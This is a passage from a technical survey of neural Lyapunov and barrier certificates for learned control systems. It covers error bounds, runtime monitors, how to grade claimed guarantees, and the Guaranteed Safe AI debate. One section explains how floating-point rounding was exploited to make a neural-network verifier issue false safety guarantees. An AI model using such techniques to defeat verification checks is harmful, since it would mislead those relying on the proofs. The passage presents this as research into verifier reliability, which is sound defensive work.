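m ≥ Lr

where L limits how fast the first three conditions can change between states. Because the margin m is at least Lr, they also hold between grid points. The loss penalises violations of all four lines. A further term keeps the slopes of both networks below chosen caps, using the sound version of LipSDP. If training succeeds, the certificate needs no separate verifier.

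The test system was a simulated pendulum with 0.01-second time steps. Anand and Zamani assumed that its Lipschitz constants were known, 1.1 for the state and 0.01 for the input, and capped the barrier's slope at 2 and the controller's at 22. To hold this pendulum near upright, the torque has to grow by at least about 9.8 newton metres per radian of tilt, so the cap leaves some room. The formula for L gives

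2 × (1.1 + 0.01 × 22 + 1) = 4.64

The paper states 4.2, apparently because it omits the controller's term. The condition still holds with the correct value, since for r = 0.00016, Lr is 0.00074, which is below the margin of 0.00076 that the trained networks reached. With the same margin, a cap ten times as high would require about 3.4 times as many grid points.

Even with these caps, a square grid with that covering radius has about 48 million points. Each condition on x′ also depends on the current controller, so every change to the controller requires new measurements at every grid point, which is easy in a simulator but unrealistic on a physical machine.

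The third condition also can't hold everywhere in a bounded safe set, because h would have to rise by m at every step forever. Anand and Zamani suggest leaving out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The proof then needs an extra check that no single step from this neighbourhood leaves the safe set. The weaker condition from an earlier section, h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), avoids the problem because it lets h decrease deep inside the set.

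### Barriers that may fall temporarily

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, relax the barrier condition in a different way. A k-inductive barrier may fall for up to k − 1 steps, by at most s each time, if it has recovered after k steps. Engineers choose k and s, and h must satisfy

h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state

h(x) < −(k − 1)s at every unsafe state

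h one step later ≥ h(x) − s, wherever h(x) ≥ −(k − 1)s

h after k steps ≥ h(x), wherever h(x) ≥ 0

From a state with h ≥ 0, the barrier can fall no lower than −(k − 1)s before step k, which is still above its value at any unsafe state. By step k it is back at zero or above, and the same argument applies again. For k = 2, the third condition is needed only where h ≥ 0.

Take the system

x₁′ = 2x₂

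x₂′ = 0.4x₁

where both coordinates start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if either exceeds 2 in magnitude. The function h = 1 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|) fails as an ordinary barrier, because the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0) lowers it from 0 to −1. But every two steps multiply both coordinates by 0.8, so h is a valid barrier with k = 2 and s = 1.

This system also has an ordinary barrier, h = 2 − max(|x₁|, 2|x₂|), which never decreases. In each of their three case studies, Wooding and colleagues show that the k-inductive barrier they found fails the ordinary condition. These results show that the relaxed condition accepts more functions, which can make training easier, though an ordinary barrier may still exist in each case.

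### Rebuilding the dynamics from one trajectory

The verifier still needs an expression for the next state. Like Hu and colleagues, Wooding and colleagues assume that the dynamics are an unknown matrix A times a known list of functions D(x), called a dictionary, so that x′ = A D(x). They record one trajectory and collect the dictionary's values at its states as the columns of a matrix D₀, and the states that follow as the columns of X₁. Without noise, X₁ = A D₀. If the rows of D₀ are linearly independent, some matrix Q satisfies D₀Q = I, and therefore

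x′ = X₁Q D(x)

This approach generalises a 2005 result by Willems and colleagues on linear systems. It recovers the system's equations without a neural model, so an SMT solver can check the barrier conditions as if the system were known.

Each of the three case studies had two state variables. For the system with exponential and trigonometric terms, dReal verified a barrier with four hidden units after one counterexample and retraining. The polynomial system took seven rounds with Z3, and the pendulum took eight with dReal.

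The proof also assumes that the system never leaves the checked region, here a square with sides of length 4. The printed equations violate this assumption in all three studies. The pendulum's angular speed nearly doubles at every step, so every trajectory leaves the square within two steps, after which the verified conditions no longer apply.

### When the dictionary lacks a term

A missing dictionary term can invalidate the certificate, whereas extra terms do no harm if the data are exact. Suppose the true system is x′ = 0.9x + 0.1x³ and the dictionary contains only x. A recorded step from 0.5 to 0.4625 gives the model x′ = 0.925x, which fits this step exactly and moves every nonzero state closer to zero. A solver would therefore accept h = 1.44 − x² as a barrier, certifying the set |x| ≤ 1.2 as safe. But the real system moves from 1.2 to 1.253, outside that set.

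The error appears one step later, when the model predicts 0.4278 but the real state is 0.4261. Engineers should therefore record more steps than the dictionary has terms and test the equations on the extra steps. The case studies used trajectories of length 5 to 7 for dictionaries of 4 to 6 terms, which leaves at most one extra step. Even a long trajectory may not reveal a term that matters only in states it never visits.

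Noise makes this test harder and distorts the coefficients. If the dictionary contains both x and x³, noiseless measurements of the same two steps determine both coefficients exactly. But if the last measurement is 0.001 too high, the estimated coefficient of x³ drops from 0.1 to 0.04, because the two starting states are so close together.

Wooding and colleagues cite work that allows for noise or for missing terms of bounded size. Samari and colleagues describe methods that certify every system consistent with noisy data, mostly for linear or polynomial dynamics. All of these methods again require the certificate to hold for an uncertainty set. A k-inductive barrier then needs a larger margin, because an error in the first step carries over into later ones.

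### Choosing between the routes

| | Learned model with a covering bound | Lipschitz bounds without a model | One trajectory and a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Grow exponentially with the number of states and inputs | Grow exponentially with the number of states | About one per dictionary term |
| Access to the system | Measurements throughout the region, collected in advance | Measurements at states the method chooses | One sufficiently varied run |
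| Changing the controller | Possible without new data if the samples cover its inputs | Requires new measurements | Possible without new data if the dictionary includes the inputs |
| Assumption about f | A known Lipschitz constant | A known Lipschitz constant for the system, with or without its controller | A complete dictionary and exact data |

If engineers can justify assuming that their dictionary is complete, the trajectory method needs by far the least data. If they know only a Lipschitz constant and the controller is fixed, adaptive sampling is usually better than fitting a network. A learned model is most useful while the controller is still changing, since engineers can test each version on the model without returning to the machine.

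Certifying from samples alone still requires assumptions about the dynamics between the samples. For any finite set of measurements, some function matches all of them but moves the state in the wrong direction at a point that was not sampled. A Lipschitz constant excludes that function if it changes too sharply, and a dictionary excludes it if no combination of the listed terms produces it. A neural model predicts the dynamics between samples, but without one of these assumptions its predictions are not proof of how the real system behaves.

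## Checking the model and certificate during operation

Engineers derive the error bound ε from a finite set of measurements and an assumption such as a Lipschitz constant. Each new measurement during operation tests that assumption. A monitor, a small program that runs beside the controller, can check that each residual is within ε, that V or h changes as the certificate requires, and that the state is still in the verified region. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, which derives such monitors from the verified model, with a proof that they are correct.

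### Comparing each residual with ε

In discrete time, the monitor subtracts the model's prediction from the next measured state. Suppose each measured state may be off by up to ν. The next measurement then adds an error of up to ν. The prediction also starts from an inexact state, which adds up to K̂ν, where K̂ is the model's Lipschitz constant. Noise therefore cannot explain a measured residual above

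ε + (1 + K̂)ν

With ε = 0.01, ν = 0.002 and K̂ = 1.1, this threshold is 0.0142. If ν and K̂ are right, a single larger residual disproves the assumption that the error never exceeds ε. The proof that V decreases everywhere then no longer applies to the real system, although V may still decrease at that state.

A small residual is much weaker evidence. It confirms the bound at only one state and input, and only if the residual is at most ε − (1 + K̂)ν, which is 0.0058 here. Even a million small residuals along a drone's usual route don't test the bound in the rest of the region.

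If the residual has a Lipschitz constant Kₑ, measuring it at one state also bounds it at nearby states. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues use this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) to calculate how long a bound on the residual will keep holding. If the bound is a constant ε, the residual is now s below it, and the system moves at speed v or slower, the bound holds for at least s/(Kₑv). With s = 0.04, Kₑ = 0.5 and v = 1, it holds for at least 0.08 seconds.

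A monitor that compares only successive measurements can miss slow drift. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, consider an aircraft that measures another's speed with an error of up to 0.1. Their model assumes that this speed is constant, so two successive readings can differ by up to 0.2. Readings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 pass each comparison. But the first reading implies a true speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the last implies one between 0.7 and 0.9, so no constant speed fits all four. Their improved monitor tracks the range of speeds consistent with all readings so far, so it detects the drift.

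### Checking V and h directly

A monitor can also test the certificate without using the model. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) estimates ḣ by computing h at successive measured states and dividing the difference by the time between them. The estimate differs from the true ḣ at the first state by at most half the interval times the fastest rate at which ḣ can change. If the estimate is below −αh by more than this error bound, the real system violates the barrier condition. Residuals that do not affect h cause no alarm. The same check is useful for stability because one rise in V shows that V is not a valid Lyapunov function, while no finite recording can show that a system will never converge.

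Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others, using an unverified barrier. The drone stayed out of the unsafe set 94% of the time, although the condition on ḣ held only 45% of the time. Most violations were therefore not immediately followed by danger. Some may have been false alarms, since the monitor did not allow for the approximation error. Retraining on the flagged states raised the safety rate to 99% and the rate at which the condition held to 91%, but they give no guarantee for the retrained controller.

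### Verifying only the states ahead

A full proof covers the whole region, but each run follows only one curve through it. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify the barrier conditions only around the states that the system is about to reach.

At each observation, their monitor computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a chosen time. The computation requires limits on the inputs but no access to the controller. If the set contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next observation. Otherwise, it follows the boundary h = 0 of the ReLU barrier from one linear piece to the next, as Ren and colleagues do. Unlike their method, it checks only the pieces that the system could reach. If any check fails, a backup controller can take over.

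Each check takes time, so it must cover a longer period than the one it guarantees. Let T be the time between observations. A check may take up to T, and its result must remain valid until the next result arrives, another T later. To guarantee the next H seconds at every moment, each check must cover 2T + H.

The case study is a satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new input every 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor from 323 random starting states:

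| Barrier network | Full verification | Runs with violations, looking 4 seconds ahead | Looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. Checks take longest near the boundary, where the set of reachable states touches many pieces.

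A successful check covers only the next few seconds, so engineers cannot know before a mission whether the monitor will interrupt it. The method also predicts the reachable states with a model, here linearised orbital equations. With a learned model, the barrier condition would need a margin, and the predicted set would have to grow at each step to account for the model's error, as in the fixed-horizon proofs described earlier.

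### Accumulating evidence in noisy systems

When random noise has no upper limit, a single bad step proves nothing. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the stochastic barrier functions B described earlier, which are at least 1 at unsafe states, in the case where B may not rise at all on average:

E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) at every safe state

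A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, given everything observed so far. If B is a supermartingale, the earlier bound on the probability of becoming unsafe reduces to the starting value of B, however long the run.

The monitor works like a gambler betting that B will rise. It starts with M = 1 and after each step multiplies M by

1 + λ(B(x′) − B(x))

The stake λ depends only on earlier steps. It stays between 0 and 1/B(x), so M never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, this factor averages at most 1 for any such stake, so M does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at M = 20 then has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over a run of any length. To keep the probability of any false alarm across 100 runs at or below 5%, engineers can raise the threshold to 2,000.

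Cao and colleagues choose the stake from recent changes in B and bet nothing when B has mostly been falling. They simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. For two valid certificates, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. They then invalidated one system's certificate by adding a disturbance, and the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starting states. For a neural barrier that was invalid from the beginning, it exceeded 5% from 79% of starting states. With a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value, these shares were only 18% and 24%.

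An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it does not mean the system will become unsafe. The disturbed system, for example, never left its safe set. A run can also become unsafe without an alarm. If B rises at every step, M grows by at most the same factor, so a rise in B from 0.1 to 1 multiplies M by at most 10. The certificate allows up to 10% of runs that start at B = 0.1 to become unsafe, so one such run is not enough to reject it at the 5% level.

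In another test, a neural network controlled a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Cao and colleagues introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without intervention, and in 19 when an alarm locked its joints. None of the 30 runs without faults caused an alarm. In some of the 19 runs, the arm left after only 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger the alarm. This test used a lower threshold early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

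### Motion between updates and errors in the estimated state

A continuous-time barrier condition must hold at every instant, but a digital controller computes an input and holds it until the next update. In the earlier example (ẋ = x + u, with h = 1 − x² and α = 1), a controller that updates once per second might choose u = −0.794 at x = 0.9. The condition allows this input, which leaves an outward speed of 0.106. As x grows, the fixed input becomes too weak, and after one second the state is at 1.08, outside the safe set.

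Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a margin that prevents this. Let T be the update interval and Δ the system's top speed, so the state moves at most TΔ between updates. Let l be the Lipschitz constant of ∇h · f̂ + αh with the input held fixed. This sum can fall by at most lTΔ before the next update, so with an exact model it is enough to require at each update that

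∇h · f̂ ≥ −αh + lTΔ

If |u| ≤ 2 in the example, then Δ = 3 and l = 10 on the safe set. Updating every 0.01 seconds requires a margin of 0.3, so at x = 1 the controller must apply u ≤ −1.15 instead of u ≤ −1. A second method in the paper bounds the second derivative of h and needs a margin of only 0.12.

Model error adds ‖∇h‖ε to the first margin, and an error of up to ν in the estimated state adds lν. With ε = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, the total is about 0.2 + 0.31 + 0.1 = 0.61. The middle term has grown because the real system may move 0.1 faster than the model. The input at the boundary must now be about −1.3 or lower.

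The monitor needs similar allowances. If L bounds the gradient of h, the true state is certain to be in the safe set only when h is at least Lν at the estimated state. Mitsch and Platzer likewise require the safety condition to hold for every true state that the sensor reading allows. The state can also leave the safe set and return between two observations. In the example, h changes by at most 6 per second, so it can dip by up to 0.03 between two equal readings 0.01 seconds apart. An alarm threshold of 0.03 allows for this dip. Discrete-time certificates also leave the time between updates unchecked, and *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a buffer that guarantees safety during that time. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker result without such a buffer, namely that a slightly larger set stays invariant if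 the sampling error is small enough.

### Responding to an alarm

The system can retreat to a smaller region where the proof still holds. A level set of a Lyapunov function remains forward-invariant if the error bound holds on its boundary, even if the bound fails elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues prove the same for a safety function computed against worst-case disturbances, provided the system uses its safe controller. The condition on an ordinary barrier function h lets h decrease inside the safe set, so engineers must verify separately that h does not decrease at a level such as h = 0.5 before using that level as a fallback.

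Engineers can certify regions for several error bounds in advance. For the earlier model f̂ = −x + x³, the certified region was |x| < 0.946 for ε = 0.1 and |x| < 0.786 for ε = 0.3. A residual of 0.2 invalidates the first certificate, but the second still applies if the state is already inside its region and no residual there exceeds 0.3. A state at x = 0.9 is outside the second region, so neither certificate covers it.

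Fisac and colleagues tested a retreat of this kind on a real quadrotor learning to fly near the ground. When they switched on a fan that the quadrotor had not encountered before, their method detected that the measurements contradicted the model and kept the quadrotor away from the uncertain region. Without this check, the disturbance could drive it into the ground despite its safety controller.

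A backup controller can replace a bad command before it reaches the motors, but a model error can be detected only after it has affected the physical system. The backup must therefore be able to recover from whatever state the system has reached by then. Its certificate should allow for a larger ε than the main controller's does, or the same error may invalidate both certificates. It must also account for inputs being held constant between updates, which changes the backup's safe set, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) explains.

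Engineers then add the new data and find out why ε was too small. The assumed Lipschitz constant may have been too low, or the system may have changed, for instance because a motor has worn out. Repeating an old measurement can distinguish these causes. If the same state and input now produce a different result, the old data no longer describe the system. Engineers have to derive the bound again, not just raise ε to the largest residual observed. They then verify the certificate against the new bound and retrain if verification fails. This usually has to happen offline. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes full recomputation during operation as infeasible for most realistic systems when safe sets are computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the method that Fisac and colleagues use.

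Some methods update the error bound while the system runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) recalibrates it from observed prediction errors and adjusts the safety margin to match. Such bounds hold only with a chosen probability, and *Neural Barriers* points out that the probabilities of independent bounds multiply. If ten independent bounds each hold with 99% probability, the probability that all ten hold is about 90%.

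### When an alarm comes too late

A program can stop when it detects a fault, but Mitsch and Platzer stress that a physical system cannot go back in time and try something else. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and each 0.1 seconds of delay adds 2 metres. If the alarm comes 30 metres from an obstacle, a backup controller that can only brake cannot prevent a collision. Henzinger and colleagues therefore suggest looking ahead by at least the time needed to stop, which is 4 seconds for this car.

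A monitor cannot detect some model errors until the system uses the input they affect. Suppose the car's worn brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared. While the car cruises, the model predicts its motion perfectly, so every residual is zero. The monitor detects the error only when the safety filter begins to brake, 40 metres from the obstacle. Stopping takes 50 metres with the worn brakes, so the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. A light test of the brakes earlier in the drive would have exposed the fault while there was still room to stop.

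## How to judge a claimed guarantee

Papers call certificates "verified" or "guaranteed" based on very different evidence. A reader should first establish which system the proof covers, then whether its assumptions hold for that system, and then whether the verifier is reliable. This order saves work because, for instance, a proof that covers only the learned model has no error bound to examine.

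### Four grades of claim

- Sampled: nobody found a violation at the states they checked.
- Model-only: the inequalities hold for the learned model f̂ at every state of the region, either because a verifier proved it or because of how the model is built.
- Conditional: the inequalities hold for every system in an uncertainty set, such as every f within ε of f̂.
- Justified: the claim is conditional, and an argument from data and stated assumptions shows that the real system belongs to the set.

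Only a justified claim is about the real system. A conditional claim is still useful to engineers who can bound their own model's error.

You can usually tell the grade from the formula given to the verifier. If it contains f̂ but no margin or residual, the claim is model-only. If it contains a margin or a residual, the claim is at least conditional, and the next step is to check where ε came from. For methods without a model, the uncertainty set is every function consistent with the samples and the assumed Lipschitz constant. Stating the result as a probability doesn't change the grade, so a 99% chance that a network with assumed noise stays safe is still a model-only claim.

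| Work | Grade | Main assumption | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Ma | Sampled | The search finds any violation, and the ensemble's spread covers the model's error | Simulated pendulum and cart with a pole |
| Dai and colleagues | Model-only | The dynamics network is exact | Simulated pendulum and quadrotors |
| Mazouz and colleagues | Model-only | The network is exact and the noise is Gaussian | Networks trained on simulated systems |
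| Min and colleagues | Model-only, or justified if the data are dense and accurate enough | Known Lipschitz constants, for the justified version | Three simulated systems with two state variables |
| Wang and colleagues | Conditional | Each component of the next state is within δ of the prediction | Simulated pendulum and docking spacecraft |
| Zhou and colleagues | Justified | Known Lipschitz constant and linearisation, and dense, exact data | Three simulated systems |
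| Hsieh and colleagues | Justified | Known Lipschitz constant of the closed loop | Simulated systems, mostly with two state variables |

None of these seven works includes a hardware test. The two with justified claims took their Lipschitz constants from the equations their methods are meant to do without. Their experiments therefore show what follows when the constant is known, but not that engineers can find one for a real machine.

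### Checking the error bound

The bound ε has to be a maximum. Zhou and colleagues trained their dynamics network on the mean squared error but correctly based ε on the largest error at any sample. If a paper reports only a mean squared error m, the error may exceed t on up to m/t² of the region. For Dai and colleagues' full quadrotor, m was about 10⁻⁴. Even if that average is right for the whole region, the error could exceed 0.1 on up to 1% of it and be larger still on smaller parts.

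If the bound depends on a Lipschitz constant, the reader should check where the constant came from. An estimate from data is probably too low, and an engineer who doesn't know the system's equations can't derive the constant from them. It is better to base the constant on physical limits, such as the motor's maximum torque and the lightest load it will carry.

It also helps to calculate how wrong the constant could be before the proof fails. In Zhou and colleagues' published figures, the true constant could be only 6% higher than the value assumed in the proof for the unicycle, and about 50% higher for the pendulum. An engineer might well estimate the constant accurately enough for the pendulum, but is unlikely to do so for the unicycle.

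The bound must also cover the inputs that the final controller applies. Min and colleagues use a covering radius that takes these inputs into account. Data recorded under an earlier controller may leave large gaps around the new controller's inputs. Suppose the recorded torques go up to 2 newton metres and the new controller applies 5 in some states. In those states, the nearest sample is at least 3 away. Even if the Lipschitz constants of the pendulum and its model are both only 33, the covering bound there is about 200, roughly 5,000 times the error that the pendulum's certificate permits.

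### Checking the regions

The certified level set must lie inside the region that the verifier checked, and that region must lie inside the one where ε holds. Papers do not always state these conditions. As printed, a lemma in the paper by Zhou and colleagues allows any level c and takes the part of the set V ≤ c that lies inside the checked region. A state can leave that part while V is still decreasing, as the pendulum left its box in the first section.

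If a verifier excludes a ball around the equilibrium, the state can end up farther from the equilibrium than the ball's radius. Suppose V = x₁² + 4.5x₂² and the excluded ball has radius 0.1. V can rise to 0.045 inside the ball, so the state can then drift anywhere in the set V ≤ 0.045, which extends to x₁ = 0.21, about twice the ball's radius. Readers should also check whether the published number is the radius or its square. In the solver query that Zhou and colleagues print, it is the square, so a value of 0.01 would exclude a ball of radius 0.1. If a paper omits the number, readers cannot tell how close to the equilibrium its guarantee reaches.

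A barrier certificate also requires someone to specify the unsafe set, and no proof can show that the specification is right. Suppose an obstacle has a radius of 1 metre, a robot has a radius of 0.3 metres, and the state records the position of the robot's centre. The unsafe set then has to extend 1.3 metres from the obstacle's centre. A valid certificate for an unsafe set that extends only 1 metre could still allow a collision. Sensor error and moving obstacles are equally easy to leave out.

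Such mistakes are more likely to matter when a controller is optimised. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper about safety proofs for AI systems in general, warns that a measurable proxy for harm may track it well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises against the proxy. A robot rewarded for speed tends to drive along the edge of its certified set, so if the set wrongly includes unsafe states near that edge, the robot is likely to enter them.

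### What hardware tests can show

A hardware test is evidence for a certificate only if it could have exposed a false assumption. Twenty successful flights from the same starting point follow nearly the same curve through the certified level set, so they leave most of it untested. A better test starts near the edge of the set, with the heaviest load the claim covers, and compares each measured residual with ε. A video of a successful run shows that the controller can work, but it is weak evidence that the bound holds.

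A long test run estimates an average failure rate over the conditions tested, whereas a certificate covers every state in its region. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that an autonomous car that drives a million miles without an intervention probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving so far without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate may stop holding if other drivers change how they behave around such cars.

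### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers usually treat networks as functions of real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) exploits this rounding to make MIPVerify produce false guarantees. MIPVerify uses a mixed-integer solver to prove that no small change to an image can alter a network's classification of it.

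The researchers dimmed each image until the verifier barely accepted it. They then had the solver find the permitted change closest to altering the classification, and added tiny random changes until rounding error changed the classification. This succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They tried five standard ways of computing the same network and found false guarantees with each. The method with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

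Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, the bound-propagation method, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images safe but none of the dimmed ones, so it did not repeat MIPVerify's mistakes on them. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a network with a unit that is never active in exact arithmetic but can be activated by rounding.

A search for the largest certified region, like the one by Yang and colleagues, can have a similar effect to a deliberate attack on the certificate, because it ends at the highest level c that the verifier accepts, a borderline case where rounding matters most. Publishing a slightly lower level is a sensible precaution, though Jia and Rinard stress that such a margin guarantees nothing by itself. A sound verifier has to round every bound outwards, and its proof is valid only for the ways of computing the network that it accounts for. Alternatively,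 engineers can restrict the network's values to coarse steps so that rounding errors cannot change the result.

The robot's computer may round much more than the verifier's. Bfloat16, a compact number format common on AI chips, stores a torque near 10 newton metres with an error of up to 0.03. Zhou and colleagues' pendulum has a mass of only 0.15 kg, so this error changes its acceleration by up to 0.8 radians per second squared, while the certificate permits an error of only 0.039. Rounding in ordinary single precision changes the acceleration by a harmless 0.00001 or so. Engineers who verify a controller in one format and run it in another have to add the difference to ε.

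Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Engineers can look for them by planting a violation and checking whether the verifier misses it. For example, with f̂ = −x + 0.01 and V = x², V rises between 0 and 0.01, but never faster than 0.00005. If a verifier skips only |x| < 0.001 and still accepts this V, either the program or the formula given to it is wrong. Engineers should switch off the gradient-based attack for this test, because it may find the violation first and leave the part of the program that produces proofs untested.

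A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier record its proof and a separate program check it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines, so people can inspect it much more easily than a solver. Some SMT solvers already produce such records, and *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, lists two of the formats, Alethe and LFSC. For branch and bound, the record could be the list of boxes with the linear bounds used on each.

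A proof checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, the faulty version of LipSDP can return a Lipschitz constant that is too small, and a checker would accept a proof based on that constant unless it also checked how the constant was derived.

### The same argument about AI in general

Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring developers of powerful AI systems to provide guarantees of this kind. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof depends on the world model just as a neural certificate depends on f̂.

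"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A neural f̂ is a trained black-box simulator, which ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws rank above those. A sound abstraction allows for everything the real system can do. Similarly, a claimed guarantee is justified only if its uncertainty set covers everything the real system can do.

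The main objection is that nobody can validate such a model for an open environment. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He also criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their output safe for humans, because he considers such a proof far beyond current biology.

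Omohundro later replied that the machines would only have to prove that a sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. That is realistic to prove, but the judgement about what is safe for humans then rests with the board, outside the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. This is the uncertainty-set method, and it has the same drawback, because a set wide enough to include everything people might do could make safety impossible to prove.

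They also suggest a probabilistic version. If the world model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% after 100 seconds. The guarantee also requires justifying p, which is no easier than justifying a Lipschitz constant.

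Their second reply is that if an AI system can carry out dangerous long-term plans, then accurate prediction must be possible, and so must accurate world models. This is plausible for the situations the system plans for. But a planner can succeed with predictions that are usually right, whereas a guarantee needs a bound on the worst error. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

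The third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three, and experience with certificates supports it. For example, readers can find the weak point in Zhou and colleagues' pendulum result because the paper publishes its constants. The reply gives a reason to write assumptions down, but doing so does not make them true.

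Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, narrowed the claim in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She thinks the approach best suits fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Her narrower claim largely concedes the objection for open environments but still covers the kind of system that certificates were designed for.

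She also relies on monitors that switch to a backup controller when observations contradict the model. Her example is a table-tennis robot by Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but nobody has bounded the simulator's error, so a proof about the robot would be model-only. If a proof depends on an error bound, a monitor can detect when the bound fails. One critic commented that such monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee.

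The approach has had a large practical trial in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has since moved away from controlling physical systems. ARIA also cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

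ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, although existing projects could finish. It explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the original plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption proved false. A call for verified security-critical systems closed on 1 July 2026.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, still includes neural certificates in its plan, with Lyapunov functions as the standard example. Software is an easier place to start because a program's rules are already written down, whereas a machine's dynamics have to be measured. Control of physical systems is to follow as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still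 have to check.
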